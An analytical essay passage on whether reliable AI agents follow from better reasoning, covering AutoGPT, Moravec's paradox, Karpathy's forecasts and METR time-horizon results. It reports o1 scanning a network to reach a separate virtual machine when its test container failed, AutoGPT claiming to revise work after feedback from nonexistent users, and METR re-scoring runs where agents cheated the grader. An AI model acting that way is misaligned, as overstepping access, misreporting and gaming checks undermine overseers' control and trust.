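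The order isn't obvious from human experience either. Plenty of people who could not pass a doctoral exam can run a shop for a week without supervision. OpenAI presumably thought the exam would be easier for language models than the shop. That is plausible, but OpenAI's scale includes no argument for it. Goldman (2024) complained in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the scale didn't even show where artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's stated goal, would fall. She also suspected that "on the verge of Level 2" was a convenient position for OpenAI, since it was neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead.

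Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the belief most directly on 18 September 2024, a few days after the company released a preview of o1. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that he said at a T-Mobile event that the move from the first level to the second had taken a while, but that the most exciting thing about the second was that "it enables level three relatively quickly".

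He gave no date. He also compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and told the audience to expect years of large improvements. "Relatively quickly" could therefore mean soon after the o1 preview, which would be a bold forecast, or soon after some much better reasoner. The second claim is hard to test, because whenever agents disappoint, one can say the reasoner wasn't good enough yet.

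The same Axios article described an early hint of what Altman meant, from OpenAI's safety tests. Testers had asked o1 to break into a piece of software, but the container holding it had stopped running. The model scanned the network, found another way in and got the information it needed from a separate virtual machine. This was one incident in a test environment, and it was worrying for other reasons. Still, a model built to reason had used the tools it had to work around an obstacle that its task description didn't mention.

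### Unhobbling

In June 2024, three months before o1, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He thought models already had most of the raw intelligence they needed and that developers were holding them back in fixable ways. He called the fixes "unhobbling". For example, a model does badly on a hard maths problem if it must answer immediately, and much better if it can write out its working.

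The best evidence in the chapter comes from METR's tests of GPT-4 on agent tasks. The base model, before any training to make it helpful, succeeded on 5% of them. The version OpenAI first released succeeded on 20%, and later training, better tools and a better scaffold raised that to nearly 40%. All three results came from the same base model, so some of the ability was already there, as Aschenbrenner claims. But so much of the gain came from other work that reasoning seems unlikely to be the only scarce ingredient.

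Aschenbrenner listed three additions that would turn a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker", one that a company could hire and brief like a new member of staff:

- Onboarding would give the model the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, perhaps by letting it read the company's documents and messages in a very long prompt.
- Longer thinking would let it work for the equivalent of months. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one) would get through 240,000 in a 40-hour week, whereas GPT-4 could use only hundreds before it lost the thread.
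- Computer use would let it join calls, send email and open the same programs as its colleagues.

He expected longer thinking to bring the largest gain. He wrote that a model might need only "a small amount" of reinforcement learning to learn to plan, search through options and notice when something looked wrong. He was soon proved right about the direction, when OpenAI trained o1 to think at length before it answered. Later measurements also fit his view. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an agent's score rises as it gets more computing to spend on a task, and that newer models make better use of the extra computing. If the score is still rising when a test ends, the agent could have done better with more computing.

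Aschenbrenner was more careful than many people who repeat the argument. He wrote that the error bars were large and that unhobbling might stall, leaving "merely expert chatbots". He thought the remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4. In a footnote, he explained that models couldn't yet work alone for long because the internet contains almost no records of someone's complete train of thought over a month-long project. Learning the skill would therefore "require a new kind of training". A new kind of training is a good deal more than the small additions in the main text, although he may have meant reinforcement learning on long tasks.

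He predicted something like a coworker by 2027, so his deadline hasn't passed. Developers have dealt with two of the limits he listed, since models now think before they answer and can operate a computer. They have made less progress on onboarding. More than a year after the essay, Karpathy was still complaining that agents couldn't retain what people told them.

Aschenbrenner also expected companies to be slow to adopt half-finished agents, because fitting each one into existing systems would take a lot of tedious work. He expected an AI that could work like a remote employee to need much less. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against his forecast, at least until the date by which he predicted such an AI would exist.

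### The AutoGPT wave

By then the belief had already failed one public test. AutoGPT came out on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4, and a similar program, BabyAGI, followed on 2 April. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* called autonomous agents the next "killer app". VentureBeat's *As AI agents like Auto-GPT speed up generative AI race* reported that within weeks AutoGPT had more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build their models. Fortune (2023) said that BabyAGI could create and run a content-marketing business, but cautioned that these were early days.

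The optimists had seen the agents get stuck but thought the problems were small. Fast Company Middle East quoted one observer who said the agents got confused and couldn't tell they were going round in a loop. He expected developers to find ways to keep them on track, and pointed out that the phenomenon was nine days old. *On AutoGPT* called loops "easy enough to fix". One commenter on the post thought that if AutoGPT's creators could prune its useless actions and cut its costs, the result would probably be "a full-on AGI".

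Avram Piltch spent a couple of weeks with both programs for his Tom's Hardware article *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, and couldn't find a practical job that either did well. He asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented company and told it to write in the privacy policy that the company collected no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it produced a policy that listed the personal data the company might collect. While writing a Windows tutorial, it displayed a plan to test the draft on a group of users. About ten seconds later, it displayed a message that it had revised the tutorial in response to their feedback, although there were no users. When he asked BabyAGI for five tutorials, it wrote the first, then replaced its list of topics and started again at number one.

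Piltch blamed the underlying models and expected better ones to make better agents. This explanation fits the privacy policy fairly well, since a stronger model is less likely to contradict a plain instruction. It is less convincing for BabyAGI, which seemed to have no memory of what it had just planned to do. The imaginary users also count against the premise about checking. AutoGPT criticised its own work at every step, but this did little good because nothing outside the model corrected it.

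Few people now use either program for real work, and IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* calls it more of an "educational sandbox". Believers can fairly say that the prediction was just early because GPT-4 didn't yet reason well enough, though Aschenbrenner, looking back on GPT-4 a year later, wrote that it could "think and reason". Unless believers say beforehand how much reasoning is enough, they can blame any agent's failure on its model's reasoning.

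### The year of agents

The next predictions came once reasoning models existed. In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. The same month, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called agents "the new digital workforce" and predicted a multitrillion-dollar industry. Fortune (2025) reported Huang's speech alongside OpenAI's first agent feature for ChatGPT, which set reminders and summarised the news. A more ambitious agent, Operator, which could book travel, was due later that month.

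Altman's prediction is hard to judge because he said "may" and didn't say what would count as joining the workforce. Programmers were using coding agents every day by the end of 2025, which is enough on a loose reading. On Karpathy's stricter reading, an agent is something like an employee or an intern, and no such agent appeared in 2025. Altman's claim about companies' output was bolder, and a tool that mainly helped programmers was not enough to make it true of companies in general.

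People at OpenAI did acknowledge that more work remained. Two weeks after *Reflections*, rumours spread that the company had already built AGI, and Altman told his followers to cut their expectations "100x". *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes Noam Brown, a leading reasoning researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". In a later interview, The Rundown AI's *The State of AI with Rowan Cheung*, Altman said he "would expect years" before there was a billion-dollar company with no people in it.

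In early 2025, engineers did much of the work of turning reasoning models into autonomous agents by hand. They usually chained several model calls together and added prompts, tools, tests and human oversight, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk the researcher Will Brown gave that February. Brown discussed whether reinforcement learning could help agents learn from experience, drawing on early results and his own experiments rather than finished products.

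### What happened with code

The best evidence for this belief comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, edits the files, and passes if the edited code passes hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, could solve 33% of the problems with the best scaffold it had tried. That December the company reported 49% for o1 and 72% for o3. Some of the fixes were public and may have been in the training data, but that was true for all three models. Through 2025 and 2026, the length of the software tasks that coding agents could finish doubled every few months.

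This is roughly what Altman had predicted three months before o3, and anyone who expected another failure like AutoGPT was wrong. The cause of the improvement is less clear. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 49% on the same test for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched o1 even though it answered without a long chain of reasoning. That weakens the idea that reasoning was the only thing missing, and suggests that training on code and tools accounted for much of the improvement. It doesn't weaken the premise about training, which was always the more important one.

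The main objection is that code is unusually easy to check. Andriy Burkov, who writes textbooks on machine learning, described how this limits training in a passage that Willison (2025) posted in April. He wrote that until recently, reinforcement learning had worked only for maths, logic and code. It had since spread to factual questions that a model can answer only by running several searches, and Burkov thought companies had probably trained their "deep search" models this way. He advised businesses outside these fields to start collecting their own data, and thought that better general-purpose models would then no longer threaten them.

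The spread to searching favours the believers, because a model that runs several searches to answer a question is already a small agent. They can also hope that habits such as testing one's work will carry over from code to other jobs. But a coding agent has an advantage while it works as well as during training, because it can run the tests and find out that it was wrong. An agent writing a business plan may have only its own opinion to rely on, as AutoGPT did with its imaginary users. The login repair gives a result within seconds, and developers can repeat it thousands of times. The content-marketing business that BabyAGI was supposed to run might take a year to show a profit or a loss, and even then it would be hard to tell how much the agent had contributed.

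## The case that acting is a separate and harder problem

Doubters think that believers, who treat acting as reasoning repeated many times, are wrong about which part is hard. They argue that working out what to do is a recent and fairly shallow human skill, and that it seems like the hard part mainly because people are bad at it.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox. For example, a robot playing chess on a real board can choose moves that beat a grandmaster more easily than it can pick up the pieces.

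Moravec's explanation was that the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement evolved over about a billion years and work so well that people don't notice the effort. Abstract thought, he argued, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it only seems difficult because we haven't mastered it. He thought it worked at all because much older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes this explanation at length in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), though he rejects it. If Moravec was right, a machine that can only reason lacks most of what makes reasoning useful to a person.

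Moravec was writing about robots, though, and the machine reasoning he praised was the kind that Shakey's planner, STRIPS, did in a small, fully described world. That skill is much narrower than answering questions about almost anything, so his examples can't show whether a good general reasoner could also act.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who criticized Shakey's simplified rooms, thought researchers should work on acting before reasoning. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued against the "symbol system hypothesis", Newell and Simon's idea that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols that stand for things in the world. In a passage reprinted in How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, he called the hypothesis "fundamentally flawed" and said it needed "largely unfounded great leaps of faith" to get to human-level intelligence. He also pointed out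 that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around, sense their surroundings and survive, and very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once those earlier abilities are in place.

Shakey planned from a stored model of its rooms, but Brooks gave his robots layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors almost directly to motors. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he describes the result as "quite broad, but not very deep".

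One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around MIT offices collecting empty drink cans. No part of its software held a plan for fetching a can. The arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, the arm pulled back as if the robot had found the can itself. After a failed grab, the robot reacted to whatever its sensors picked up next, which gave it basic error recovery with hardly any reasoning.

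The method made sturdy machines, and a company Brooks co-founded later sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner. But nobody has, by adding more layers, turned a robot that collects cans into one that can plan a business trip. Language models also developed in the opposite order from the one Brooks recommended. They could write fluently and do a good deal of reasoning before they could act reliably.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that researchers could study complete agents without building robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and working in one avoids many side issues that come with cameras and motors. Today's coding agents work in such environments, and they use something close to Brooks's method, since the scaffold sends the model the actual result of each action before the model chooses the next. Brooks seems to have been right that an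 agent should keep checking the world, though his view that it needed a body before it could reason seems mistaken.

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had called McCarthy's airport paper half-baked, later made a more general complaint about AI researchers, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Bar-Hillel said that whenever researchers got a computer to do something new, they believed the remaining steps were only "an exercise in technical ability". He thought that getting a computer to do something a little was a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well. Dreyfus called the researchers' belief the first-step fallacy.

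Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous, because the so-called first step might not lead towards the goal at all. He compared some of the period's research to "tree-climbing with one's eyes on the moon". He criticized, among others, a program by Ross Quillian that represented the meanings of words but covered only 50 or 60 of them. Marvin Minsky had included it in a 1968 collection. Minsky estimated that great intelligence would need a million facts, and admitted that the programs in the book would "bog down inexorably as the information files grow", but he still described them as steps towards ways of handling knowledge. Dreyfus replied that nobody can call something a first step without a reason to think that more such steps would reach the goal.

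Treating an early success as the start of a path is sometimes right. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in December 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and by October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour. But it is a fallacy to expect the later steps to work only because the first one did. Even steady progress isn't enough to justify the inference, since someone climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every branch. The inference is reasonable when there is a separate reason to think the same method will keep working, such as knowing roughly what resources each further step requires and having them available. Minsky had reason to expect the opposite, because he knew that his programs got worse as they grew.

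By this standard, the people who called AutoGPT's loops easy to fix in April 2023 committed the fallacy, because they had seen little more than some impressive runs. Believers have a better argument for coding agents, because a training method has already worked on many kinds of checkable problem and they can explain why it should work on more. For work that nobody can check quickly, they are closer to Minsky's position.

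Doubters make the opposite mistake when they treat a current failure as permanent. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented a robot arm that could beat beginners at the game.

### Erdil's extension to agency

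Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, has applied Moravec's argument to office work. He co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all jobs, but he expects that to take decades.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that evolution must mostly have designed how the brain learns rather than what it knows, because the human genome contains far too little information to set the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. He estimates that a brain has done between 10²³ and 10²⁵ calculations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use more computing than that, and much more data, so if people are still better at some tasks, their brains must have better methods of learning them. He expects the brain's learning methods to be best for skills that are very old and have mattered a great deal for survival.

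Such skills are easy to overlook because nearly everyone has them. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, while no such gap exists in how much energy people get from a meal. People judge difficulty by how far the best outdo the rest, so they rate chess as harder than walking. In a podcast with his colleague Matthew Barnett, Erdil argues that the wide range of human chess ability suggests evolution never optimised it. Erdil and Barnett estimate that going from club player to world champion takes about a 100,000-fold increase in computing and software efficiency combined.

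He then adds agency to the list of old, widely shared skills. He uses the term for things like adapting a plan when circumstances change and doing simple tasks competently. Almost every job requires these skills, though people rarely list them on a CV.

His favourite evidence was Claude's attempt to play the video game Pokémon Red. The model had learned from many online guides and could probably have told a stuck player how to get through the Mount Moon cave, but when it played the game itself, it was stuck there for days. Barnett had seen something similar with OpenAI's Operator, which got stuck in loops on web pages because it couldn't work out which button led to the next page.

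Erdil thinks this weakness is separate from forgetting things during long tasks, because models also failed at very short ones. In one puzzle, a model had to find a password in a row of numbered files and paid a dollar for each command. Under the rules, only one file had a password, and if any file was empty, all the lower-numbered files were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Reasoning models opened files at random until they found it. In another puzzle, the password was worth three dollars and was in one of ten files, chosen at random. Finding it takes five or six looks on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but the models usually played and lost money.

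These examples show that poor memory can't be the whole problem. They are weaker evidence that acting is separate from reasoning, since both puzzles are reasoning problems and the models reasoned badly. Erdil replies that a model might well solve the same puzzle if someone presented it as a puzzle, though he offers this as a guess. If he is right, there is a gap between knowing and acting.

When Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, Patel made a good objection to the evolutionary argument. He said that animals can't book flights or carry out unfamiliar plans, so long-range planning must be a recent human skill, and by Moravec's logic it should be easy for AI. Erdil answered that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that humans pulled ahead largely because language and culture let them learn from one another. Patel replied that a lion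 hunts gazelles by instinct and would struggle if told to find lizards in the Sahara. Erdil thought an untaught human wouldn't do much better. I think both have a point, because "agency" covers both a lion's persistence in stalking its prey and a manager's plan for next year. Only the first is very old, so we can't infer from the skill's age how hard agency as a whole will be.

Erdil made a stronger argument when Patel suggested that most computer work consists of tasks like booking a flight. He agreed that AI would probably be able to book one by the end of 2025, but said that describing computer work this way was like describing everything a person does as a series of simple movements, when the difficulty lies in putting them together. Besiroglu had a similar answer to Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling. He said that someone in 2020 could have called AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program,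 a small general intelligence that just needed training on text, and would have been wrong. He expects the method that finally produces agency to come after years of supporting work and to look simple in hindsight, as reasoning models do now.

Computers' speed advantage over people shrinks on agentic tasks, which is another sign that agency is harder for machines. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research agent. We would expect this pattern if AI is moving into skills that evolution has refined more. It could also just mean that newer tasks need larger models, which run more slowly.

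Erdil and Besiroglu said they would change their minds if a model finished a game that had no guides and was released after the model's training data ended. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon, a weaker version of this test, in May 2025, within weeks of the podcast. It had help from a scaffold that supplied information about the map.

### A law or a selection of examples

According to Narayanan, nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and compare the ratings. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, because they make good research goals, and tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because they make good products. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, like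 measuring how bright an image is, and others that are hard for both, like predicting share prices. With those left out, machines and people are bound to look as if they have opposite strengths.

Some forecasts based on Moravec's paradox have also been wrong. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that is easy for people and hard for machines until about 2012, when neural networks became much better at recognising objects. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks before Moravec's book appeared. The post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the milder claim that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are weakly related rather than opposite.

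Erdil's version is better than the original because it predicts which tasks AI will automate first. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate much of mathematics, research and programming before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, and so far that order looks right. But his two signs that a skill is hard to automate, how little people differ in it and how long ago it evolved, can conflict. Conversation should have been hard by the first sign, since almost every adult speaks at least one language fluently, but easy by the second, since language evolved recently. Chatbots did arrive before household robots, and Erdil admits that the measure of human differences doesn't always work.

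Management raises the same problem. The 2024 essay put large parts of senior management among the early candidates, because it is a recent skill and managers vary enormously. Yet much of a senior manager's job is long-range planning and adapting to events, which Erdil later described as the hard part. He expected AI to help managers rather than replace them, which reduces the conflict. Still, the evolutionary argument is too vague about agency to be strong evidence by itself. The failures Erdil collected are better evidence, but they go out of date quickly.

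Narayanan's criticism also challenges the belief that autonomy follows easily from reasoning. He doubts that there is a general reasoning skill that a machine could master and apply anywhere. Legal arguments, for instance, get none of the instant feedback that a chess program learns from. If he is right, a model may reason well about code but badly about law, and some apparent failures to act will be failures to reason about an unfamiliar subject.

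### Karpathy's decade of agents

Karpathy's doubts come mostly from building these systems and watching forecasts about them fail. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. He had no detailed calculation behind his estimate of a decade, and said that it was an intuition drawn from about 15 years in the field. His list of what agents lacked included:

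- enough intelligence to do an intern's work
- good handling of images and other input besides text
- the ability to use a computer
- continual learning, the lack of memory he had complained about

Karpathy's best example of the limits of agents' intelligence came from nanochat, a minimal copy of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. He had just spent about a month writing it and found that coding agents hindered him more than they helped. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight graphics chips during training, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safety checks he didn't want and used outdated functions. They were more helpful when he rewrote one component in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well, because he had a working version in another language and tests to check the new one. He concluded that the models were poor at writing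 code that nobody had written before.

He also had doubts about reinforcement learning, because it rewards every step of a successful run, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Unlike a person, the model doesn't review a success to work out which parts were good. Still, he thought every earlier method had been worse.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that a decade "seems like an eternity". He thought developers could fix many of the gaps quickly if they put in the work, particularly in computer use. He also objected to Karpathy using the past ten years to judge how much would change in the next ten, because investment had grown so much and AI was already speeding up AI research.

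Events since then have mostly favoured Mowshowitz. Models now operate computers and handle images far better than they did. Karpathy himself wrote in January 2026 that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete in November, and about 80% through agents in December. In March he let an agent run experiments on nanochat for about two days, and it found around 20 changes that improved training. Agents had been no help on the same project five months before, although this one had the advantage of a score after every experiment. Continual learning has progressed the least of the items on his list. Agents can save notes and read them later, but they don't get better at a job the way an intern does.

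### The march of nines

Karpathy's other argument, the march of nines, is about reliability and doesn't depend on any missing ability. He counts 90% reliability as the first nine and says that each nine takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla got through two or three in five years.

Each additional nine of reliability cuts the failure rate to a tenth. If each nine takes *c* units of effort, a total effort of *E* brings the failure rate to 10 to the power of −*E*/*c*, so failures fall exponentially with effort. How long it takes to reach a given failure rate depends on how fast total effort grows.

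Suppose each nine of reliability takes as much work as a team now does in a year. If the team stays the same size, five nines take five years. If its effort doubles every year, it does enough work for one nine in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, so it reaches the fifth nine halfway through the third year. Ten nines take ten years at constant effort and less than three and a half with doubling. At Tesla's pace of roughly two years per nine, an agent that is 90% reliable today would need about eight more years to reach 99.999%. That is close to Karpathy's decade, but AI developers have been increasing their computing much faster than a typical engineering team grows. Besiroglu told Patel that training runs had grown by nine or ten factors of ten since 2012, and that perhaps three or four more were possible before the cost became a sizeable share of the world economy.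 If he is right, effort can't keep growing this fast for very long.

The claim that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work may also be too optimistic, because failures get harder to find as they become rarer. To collect 100 failures, developers need about 1,000 runs of a system that works 90% of the time and about 100,000 runs of one that works 99.9% of the time. If finding failures is most of the work, each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before. Even if total effort doubled every year, each further nine would then take more than three years. This matters less for software, where an agent can attempt thousands of test jobs overnight, than for a job that takes months and happens differently every time.

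Patel doubted that self-driving cars were a good guide, because much of their delay came from work on basic perception and common sense, which he said language models now provide. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this they really provide, but he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. He also didn't think every task needs many nines of reliability. A quick program for personal use can fail one time in ten and still be useful, whereas a mistake in software that stores millions of people's Social Security numbers could expose them all.

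## The case that reliability rises steadily with ability: measurements of task length

In his march of nines, Karpathy treats reliability as improving at a regular pace, but he could give only a rough estimate of that pace from his years at Tesla. People who hold the middle view, that reasoning and reliable action improve together, think researchers can measure the pace for AI agents. They expect agents at any given time to complete short tasks reliably and long ones only occasionally, and they expect the tasks in both groups to get longer as models improve.

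Most of the evidence comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes this mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use, which is roughly what the middle view predicts.

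### From human working time to a success curve

METR began with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

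To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays skilled people to do them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR recruits mainly through its staff's professional networks and tests candidates in their subject. It pays $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for beating everyone else's time on the same task. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give, so a single slow attempt has less influence.

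Next, METR gives the model a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring software, and re-score them where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from human time. METR works with the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty. On that scale it fits a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

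P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve to maths problems and contrasts it with exponential decay, which the constant-hazard model predicts and which has no separate parameter for steepness.

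### GPT-5 as a worked example

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models, according to METR's report on the model, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

Those two points determine the curve. The formula sets the odds of success at (h/t)^b, and an 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (137/25)^b = 4 and b is about 0.81. GPT-5's predicted success is then roughly 94% on a five-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. The predicted decline is gradual, with each doubling of the task's length cutting the odds of success by a little over 40%.

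The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at only about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have risen in much the same way.

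A 50% chance of success is also an average over tasks, some of which a model completes every time and others never. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. All the runs by one model on one task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were independent and succeeded at the chance the curve predicts.

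Much of the curve therefore reflects a difference between tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't, rather than random slips. This helps a company that gives an agent the same few jobs every day, because the company can find out which ones the agent can do. But six successes are weak evidence of high reliability, since an agent that fails one time in ten still has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

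### Human hours and running time

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR says explicitly that it doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go.

An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon and achieve nothing. AutoGPT spent 45 minutes on its faulty website in 2023, while METR estimates that GPT-4, the best model available at the time, had a 50% horizon of under four minutes.

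METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The task lengths are also based on how long a newcomer takes. METR's contractors get about the same instructions as the agent and have never seen the project before, so METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A job that takes a contractor two hours could take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

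### From under an hour to more than a day

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of those estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
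|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

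GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in this revision, although the model hadn't changed. If the curve's steepness stayed the same, the model's predicted success on an eight-hour task rose from 26% to 34%, mostly because METR had changed the tasks.

The revision also shortened the doubling time for recent models. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and for models released since 2024, from 109 to 89. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, which makes a line through them steeper. Progress did speed up after 2023, but the size of the speed-up depends quite heavily on which tasks METR uses.

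The rise has been fast but fairly smooth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reports that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, and that no single model made a very large leap. There had been reasonable arguments for a sudden jump that year, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, because companies were putting far more computing into reinforcement learning, but it didn't happen. This supports the middle view more than a version of the belief in which agents arrive all at once when reasoning passes some threshold.

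By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and she decided her prediction had been much too conservative. METR's tasks included 19 software jobs that would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra's post, the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. With so few failures on the longest tasks, METR could hardly distinguish a model with a horizon of 6 hours from one with a horizon of 60. In May it added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

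METR's update of 20 November 2026 uses new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment, as Newsroom America reported.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, whereas a seven-month doubling time gives a little over threefold. Doubters who expected agents to stall on tasks of a few hours were wrong. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, slightly slower than the 89 days METR had estimated in January for models since 2024. The tasks differ, so progress may not have slowed, but these figures don't show it accelerating either. Cotra's original guess of 24 hours also looks better than she thought in March, though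 the tasks she had in mind were easier than the ones METR used in November.

### How far 80% trails behind 50%

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons and had grown at a similar rate. GPT-5 fits this ratio well, since its 50% horizon of 137 minutes is about five and a half times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

In early 2026, METR's best 80% horizon was about an hour and ten minutes, while Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was around 12 hours. These estimates give a ratio of about ten, but the interval on the 12 hours is so wide that the true ratio could easily still have been five. A ratio of ten would mean that dependable work was falling further behind. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be between five and six hours if the ratio is now five, and under three hours if it is ten.

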